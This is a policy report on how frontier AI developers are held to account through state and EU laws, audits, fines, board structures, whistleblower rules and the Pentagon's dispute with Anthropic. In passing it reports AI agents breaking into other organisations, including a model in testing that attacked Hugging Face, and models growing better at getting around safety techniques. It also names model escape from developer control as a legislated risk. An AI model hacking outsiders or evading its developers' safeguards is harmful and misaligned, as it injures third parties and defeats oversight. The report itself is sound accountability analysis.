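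The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice away from the factories. Pollution is also easier to measure than the quality of a company's safety controls. That probably makes AI auditors easier to influence, because nobody can recheck their opinions with an instrument.

Under SB 813, California will set criteria for approving organisations that assess AI risks, but developers don't have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer that did would pay market rates, and the payment couldn't depend on the audit's result. If someone later sued the developer, a proper audit would be relevant evidence but wouldn't settle the case.

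CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the companion law, which will bar unregistered people from selling the AI audits it covers. The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the state. Auditors must not seek a job with a company while auditing it, but the summary includes no ban on taking one afterwards.

The European Commission has a stronger power under the AI Act. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. Those experts answer to the Commission rather than the developer. Illinois could similarly choose the auditors and bill developers for them, since it already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its own law.

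That wouldn't create more qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers may not have auditing experience or enough independence. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that legislators must first define what an audit should measure. His members would benefit from a delay, but his concern is reasonable, because two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company if nobody has defined good controls.

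### What a fine costs

Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, or roughly $67,000 a minute.

| Penalty | Where it applies | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | 15 minutes |
| $3 million | Later violations in New York or Illinois | 45 minutes |
| $1.05 billion | The EU, at 3% of $35 billion | 11 days |

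SB 53 originally had a maximum penalty of $10 million, which Anthropic would earn in two and a half hours. The amendments that narrowed the definition of an incident also cut the maximum to $1 million. The EU bases its fine on turnover in the previous financial year, so a fine in 2026 would have depended on Anthropic's much smaller 2025 revenue.

Suppose a developer's framework promises a safety test that would delay a release by a week, and the delay would cost 1% of that week's revenue, or about $6.7 million. A developer that cared only about money would skip the test and pay California's $1 million fine, even if it was certain to be caught. If it faced a possible European fine of $1.05 billion instead, it would run the test if it thought the chance of that fine was above 0.64%.

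American states set penalties per violation, so they can add up. If a developer concealed 80 reportable incidents, California could seek $80 million, or about 20 hours of Anthropic's revenue. In New York or Illinois the total could reach $238 million, about two and a half days' revenue, if a court applied the higher penalty for later violations to every violation after the first. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but its penalty clause mentions only large developers.

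Developers that break these laws risk more than the fines, which can look small on their own. Evidence that a company ignored its own framework could help a victim prove negligence, and would embarrass a company that markets itself on safety. The European Commission can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could easily cost more than any fine under the American laws.

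No developer appears to have paid a penalty under any of these laws by early December 2026. For most of the laws this isn't surprising, because New York's and Illinois's hadn't taken effect and the Commission had been able to fine model developers for only four months. California's law had been in force for 11 months, but when the state sued OpenAI over its agents in November, it relied on older laws, which can apply even when no one has died.

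### What companies promised

Before these laws existed, governments relied mostly on promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made safety commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more joined them over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was just over half. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

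Outsiders couldn't tell whether a company that scored zero had broken its promise or had protected its weights well without describing how. SB 53 has since partly fixed this by requiring large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

Companies can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic used to pledge that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version of its safety policy dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But a pledge to pause is most valuable when rivals are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue.

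In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. The change could be valuable, since an evaluator already working at OpenAI might have noticed the warning signs in May or June, whereas METR studied only a week of events there, after the attack on Hugging Face. As of early December, neither company appears to have announced that its evaluators had started work. How much they could achieve would depend on whether they could publish their findings without the company's permission.

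On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it. The accord is still more specific than many of the 2023 commitments, since anyone can check whether a company has appointed an auditor. No company seems to have published an audit under it, though two months is a short time to complete one.

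In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training after their agents had broken into other organisations. The pauses were the strongest measures of the year, but neither company was carrying out any of these promises.

A promise can still have legal effects if it misleads people. California's suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, and a company that announced embedded evaluators but never let them in could face a similar claim. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.

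### Should Congress replace the state laws?

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has divided Congress more than any other question about AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and excluded states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

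In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years but still let states regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers could have owed up to $1 million a day for violations. That is about 1% of what Anthropic earns in a day, but a company that ignored the law for a year could have owed $365 million. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum.

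Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would set only a federal minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. The revised bill would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan hasn't released the full text, and Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

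Two other proposals compete with the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Nobody had published its text by mid-September, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests (Stan, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, 2026). The bills differ over who could stop a dangerous model, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes that part of the FRONTIER Act.

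| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What happens to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | The July version bars new obligations in three areas. The November outline keeps stricter state laws |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Department of Commerce asks | It overrides some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
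| Senate draft | The government, though the company could challenge the decision in court | It overrides state AI laws, though its exact scope is unclear |

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could stop a model only after persuading a judge that the model could foreseeably cause more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, in the near future. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

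These limits would protect Anthropic's business, but they would also make it harder for an administration with a grudge to punish a developer, and a court has already found that the government retaliated against Anthropic. The limits would also slow the government's response. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but officials would first need evidence about a model that the developer understands much better than they do. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX first and left the arguments for later, and the Senate draft seems closer to that approach.

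Anthropic's draft is stronger than the Illinois law in one respect. Outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and would have to notify it within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger. An Illinois auditor reports to the company that hired it, which then sends the state a redacted copy.

According to Crowell & Moring, the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking. Such a law would help victims like Hugging Face more than any of the disclosure rules would. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks.

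Industry argues for preemption on the grounds that companies need one national rulebook. Schruers complains that some states require online services to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it. His association estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, and the association counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone.

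The complaint is weaker for frontier safety laws. California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and Latham & Watkins thinks a company that complies with the California and New York laws will need only modest changes to comply with most of the Illinois law. California and Illinois also let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, though California's provision covers only incident reports.

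Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, argues that states acted because Congress didn't, and that they can test different approaches. He opposes suspending the states' power for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI". But he accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and override state law only where it directly conflicts with federal law.

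A federal minimum along Butler's lines seems the better choice for now. Nobody yet knows whether a 72-hour deadline or a mandatory audit will make developers safer, and Congress would learn more by letting states try them. Congress would have a better case for overriding state rules if they began to contradict each other, or if it had passed something at least as strict. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expects a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers doubts that whatever passes will be comprehensive.

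## Can a company's own structure hold its leaders to account?

The people best placed to stop a dangerous model are the directors and employees of the company that built it. Directors can delay a release or dismiss the chief executive, and employees may know about a danger months before any regulator does. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a separate body power over the board, hoping that body will put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict.

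### What directors owe, and to whom

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, as is OpenAI's main business and most large American companies. Directors of Delaware corporations owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit instead of their own. Judges rarely second-guess informed directors who had nothing personal to gain from a decision. Most companies' charters also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a shareholder who wants money from them usually has to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

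Directors can spend heavily on safety if they think it will help the company in the long run, but they can't openly put outsiders' interests ahead of shareholders'. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the two men who controlled Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, for adopting defences against a minority shareholder, eBay, to protect the site's community spirit. The judge held that people who run a for-profit company must try to make it more valuable for its shareholders. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner.

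A public benefit corporation gives directors more freedom. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

A developer's conduct plainly affects the patient in the hospital case, but the directors owe that patient no duty under Delaware law. Only shareholders can sue over the balance. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's last private valuation, 2% was worth about $19 billion. Since the company listed, about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83 have been enough, so a pension fund or a well-funded campaign group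 could now bring a case.

A lawsuit against directors for putting profit ahead of safety would probably lose. If the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, a judge must accept the balance they struck unless no sensible person would have approved it. No Delaware court appears to have ruled against directors for striking the wrong balance. The law protects directors who choose safety over profit much better than it protects the public from directors who choose profit.

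### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that someone other than investors would choose most of the board. The trust's designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it would elect a growing number of directors. According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

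The trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when it announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, is also a trustee, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported another appointment in October. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. That's a fair description of these four. Trustees can ask experts for technical advice, but experts may be less able to give them the confidence to say no.

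The trust has less control over the choice of a fourth Anthropic director than over the choice of the first three, though news reports often say it picks four of the company's seven directors.

| Seats | Who chooses the director | What limits that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nothing beyond the trust's own rules |
| Three | Shareholders | The founders have 50.1% of the votes through their Class F share |
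| One | The trust | The board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and to any removal |

La Nación reports that Anthropic's founders are likely to control its nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but the company is using an exemption to include its president, Daniela Amodei.

If management wants to release a model and the trustees think it needs three more months of tests, the trustees can't order a delay. They can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can ask the four directors they chose to vote against the release. It fails by four votes to three if all four do, but passes by the same margin if one of them, the seventh director, sides with the founders. Replacing the other three wouldn't help, because the trustees would still have only three votes.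 The trust's majority therefore depends on one person, whose appointment the founders can probably veto and whom they can probably protect from removal.

Founders and shareholders can also abolish the trust, but all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights must approve, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

A 2024 forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. The requirement that all seven founders agree to end the trust partly addresses the complaint, because Amazon, Google and public investors can't end it by themselves, and any one founder could block termination. But it doesn't protect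 the trust if the founders all agree, and they have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020. The NDTV opinion article *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* warns of groupthink among them.

The trust isn't known to have overruled the founders on anything. Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders helped Anthropic hold back its Mythos model for several months in 2026, when the company believed it was ahead of its rivals. That decision was cautious, but because the two sides agreed, it didn't test whether the trust could overrule the founders.

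### What the OpenAI Foundation can stop

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a business to raise money. In October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. The Foundation controls the business through a separate right to appoint and remove all its directors.

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of Delaware and California not to oppose the plan. They obtained several conditions.

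- On safety and security, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on that of the business, whose meetings he can attend. The first chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.
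- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

The first condition is stricter than Delaware's ordinary rule for public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh safety against profit. OpenAI also has an outside enforcer that Anthropic lacks, an attorney general, who doesn't need to own shares to go to court. Under Anthropic's 2023 design, only the company and large, long-standing groups of its shareholders could sue to enforce the trust. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who negotiated the state's conditions, has already sued OpenAI over its agents' break-ins, although his suit relies on older laws.

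The main weakness is that the Foundation largely supervises itself. When the new structure took effect, seven of its eight directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the board of the business. Directors who approved a release on one board are unlikely to overrule it on the other. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, didn't serve on both boards.

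The committee can also review safety practices, including those for models still in testing, like the one that attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have said whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before July, or whether the committee ordered the later pauses. A critic of the structure told Fortune that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement so that its shares would be easier to sell.

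### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

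The directors reversed the dismissal without a court order because the company would have been worth very little without its staff. They had weakened their position by giving the staff almost no explanation. A more patient board might have held out, but it would have risked destroying OpenAI and losing its researchers to Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no power over them.

A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded in 2024 that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The dispute was therefore not simply between safety and profit, but a board with a stronger safety case would have faced the same threat from its staff to quit.

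The committee's power to delay a release may be easier to use than the board's power to dismiss Altman was, because a delay of a few months would probably provoke less resistance than removing a popular chief executive. After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel assured investors and customers that the same thing couldn't happen there, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. That must have reassured customers who feared losing a supplier overnight, but it is less reassuring to anyone who wants a board that can dismiss its chief executive.

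### When directors don't watch for danger

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee a serious risk. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Delaware decision. Directors act disloyally if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for learning about the company's central risks, or if they knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. The company's charter can't excuse them from paying damages for this, and shareholders can bring the claim however few shares they own.

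Shareholders nearly always lost these cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, a Texan ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder used his legal right to inspect company records and found no sign in the board's minutes of regular discussions about food safety, although managers had known of contamination for years. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit continue because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. The parties settled for $60 million.

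Two years later another Delaware judge allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had no board committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors had treated the first crash largely as a public-relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, so the directors paid nothing themselves and the victims' families received none of it.

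Safety is surely mission critical to a frontier developer too. Anthropic's directors could hardly claim not to know the danger. Nolan reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. But because Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and OpenAI has its Foundation's committee, a shareholder would probably have to prove that directors knew about specific warnings and ignored them in bad faith. In 2025 Delaware made that harder by limiting the records shareholders can inspect mostly to formal documents such as minutes.

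The SolarWinds case shows how much bad management Delaware judges will tolerate. Russian hackers had used the company's software to enter its customers' networks. Shareholders complained that the full board hadn't discussed cybersecurity for more than two years, but a judge dismissed their suit in 2022. He found neither bad faith nor a violation of law by the company. Most successful Caremark claims involve such a violation.

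New AI laws may make such a violation easier to find, because a large developer that breaks its own safety framework now also breaks California's SB 53. If directors knowingly tolerated repeated breaches and a disaster followed, shareholders could try to make them pay for the company's losses, which could be far larger than the state's fine.

### Could an executive go to prison?

American food and drug law goes further. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors can convict an executive who had the authority to prevent a violation but failed to do so, without proving that he intended the violation or even knew about it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain after inspectors found rats in a warehouse. He was fined $250, but penalties have sometimes been heavier. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010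 made thousands of people ill, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, who ran the egg company responsible, were each sentenced to three months in prison.

The doctrine applies only where a statute makes the underlying conduct a crime. No American law appears to make it a crime to release an unsafe frontier model, and the state safety laws provide only for civil penalties against the company. An executive could still face ordinary charges for lying to investigators or helping someone commit a crime.

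A legislature could adopt the same doctrine for AI, and it would reach founders whom shareholders and fines cannot easily deter. But it would be hard to justify while nobody can define a safe model, because an executive could go to prison over a danger that no one knew how to prevent. It might also discourage careful people from taking charge of safety. A narrower offence, such as hiding a serious incident from a regulator, would avoid most of these problems. It would also fit the British approach to senior bankers, who must know in advance what they are answerable for.

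### Employees who speak up

Directors and prosecutors can act only on what they know, and staff usually learn of problems first. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause, and OpenAI released former employees from it.

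SB 53 prohibits frontier developers in California from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to their managers. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to its officers and directors every quarter. The quarterly reports could matter in a Caremark case, because directors who received a written warning can't easily claim they weren't told.

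However, the special protection covers only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Contractors aren't covered, and neither is someone who goes to a newspaper instead of an official.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors across the country who report AI security flaws or violations, and employers couldn't make them sign those rights away. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it as of early December 2026.

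In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI staff had discussed her violent ChatGPT conversations months earlier, and that some had wanted to warn the police. The company banned her account but decided that the messages didn't show a credible and imminent threat. A shooting like this is well below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, so the law's special protection probably wouldn't have covered an employee who contacted the police despite the company's decision.

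OpenAI has admitted that it missed or failed to act on warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, which may be a similar failure. If employees raised those signs and managers dismissed them, better whistleblower protection might have led the employees to alert a regulator before July. If nobody recognised the signs as warnings, such protection would have made no difference.

### When safety costs money

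Leaders of AI companies sometimes give up money for safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange between Dario Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei cited the delay to Mythos, aggressive filtering of biological questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin pointed to Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause and to a draft bill that would override parts of state law. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's choices were expensive. But the founders seem to have made these choices willingly, so the choices are better evidence of what the founders value than of what the trust could make them do.

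The November 2023 dispute is the only known case in which a board used its formal power against the head of a frontier developer, and the board lost. That favors the view that founders, staff and investors will prevail when enough money is at stake. But it is only one case, and the directors handled it badly.

Anthropic's stock-market listing has raised the amount of money at stake. Its employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, and each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the share price will react if a safety decision hurts profits, and that investors will then have reasons to pressure the company. Employees whose savings fall might do the same. But employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, and those who made $4 million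 that way could afford to resign in protest.

Public investors can't vote the founders out, but the founders still need their money. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost seven times its cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its offering raised $81.3 billion, but would have raised only about $41 billion at half the share price, so a delay that frightened investors could make the next data centre much harder to pay for. OpenAI, which NPR reports has postponed its own listing, also has to persuade investors to keep funding its losses.

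A listing also brings new scrutiny. Anthropic must now publish its finances every quarter, and Gadinis expects it to answer many more questions about safety to win investors' trust. Shareholders who lose money because a company misled them can sue under federal securities law. They would struggle to complain about caution, since Anthropic warned them, according to The Straits Times, that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price. At the Nasdaq ceremony, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe. Courts often treat such promises as too vague to sue over, but a false statement about whether the company had run a particular safety test would be specific enough.

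## Who holds governments to account for what they do with AI?

Governments can sue AI companies, fine them and take their products off the market, but they also buy from them. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

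The American government might become a shareholder too. Sam Altman had suggested that leading AI companies give the government 5% of their equity, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. President Trump later said "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). His model was Intel, in which the government bought about 9.9% of the shares in 2025 without getting a board seat.

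If the US government took a stake in OpenAI like the one it holds in Intel, officials would have a reason to protect the share price but would gain no say over safety. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. If a safety agency delayed a model and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth, the government would lose $7 billion. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, opposes such stakes. BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* quotes him as saying, "We don't want government to get in the middle."

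### The regulator that also promoted

The Department of Commerce promotes exports of American AI, licenses sales of advanced chips to China and houses the government's centre for testing frontier models. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Trump said the government would take a quarter of the revenue. Lau and colleagues report that by May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. When Huang resigned in November 2026 over a national-security scandal, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take him back, which it did 11 days after he left. An official who wanted to refuse Nvidia a licence would know that the president backed its chief executive, though none of this proves that Commerce granted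 a licence it should have refused.

The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict from 1954 to 1974, when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1965 scientists working for the commission estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill about 45,000 people. The commission didn't publish the work until 1973, when campaigners were about to force its release under freedom-of-information law. By then some of its own engineers doubted that emergency cooling systems would work, and had complained that their managers discouraged them from saying so.

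When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, it gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to another agency. The split helped, but the regulator inherited its staff from the old commission. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the regulator worked. A government that wants an independent AI regulator would do better to create one before a department like Commerce has spent 20 years both promoting and regulating AI.

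### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

The Pentagon originally accepted terms that banned it from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding on each attack. But Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough to be trusted with killing, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do with Americans' data. The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over its decisions.

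On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but gave him three days to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government, or he might instead treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide it without restrictions.

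Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon completed the formal designation a few days later. The next day Michael, who had written the four-page memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

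The Pentagon relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they disagreed.

| Question | District court in California, August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, under a law on defence procurement | Yes, under a separate supply-chain law |
| Did the government punish it for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because contract talks had failed |
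| Should Anthropic have had a chance to respond first? | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent |
| What can the government do now? | It can end its contracts, but can't enforce the wider bans | It can keep Claude out of Pentagon work, including work by contractors |

In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, and that claim rested largely on the company's criticism in the press. Lin also thought it implausible that officials feared sabotage by Anthropic, since they were still trying to hire the company.

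The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation during the lawsuit. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon in wartime, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. In September two of its three judges accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but ruled that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude and can update it, so the company could in theory change what the model will do.

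The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her argument is stronger, because the majority's reasoning would apply to every AI developer that updates its models. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now also be a supply-chain risk.

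The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument on its side. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight wars. A commander could also reasonably object to a weapon with software that might refuse an order. But the Pentagon could address both concerns by buying another model, as Lin said it was free to do. Barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic did not help commanders.

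On 18 November the government opposed Anthropic's request for the full appeals court to rehear the case (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). As of early December, the court doesn't seem to have decided.

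The lawsuits made officials explain themselves, and one judge called their treatment of Anthropic, a supplier, illegal and baseless. But neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, so the Pentagon could probably use a rival's model for whatever Anthropic wouldn't allow with Claude. The people the military might watch or target had no part in either case, and would find it much harder than Anthropic did to bring one.

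### One man's claim against Michigan

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent. Governments usually consent to only some kinds of claims, so a person with a good case against a company may have none against a government that did the same thing.

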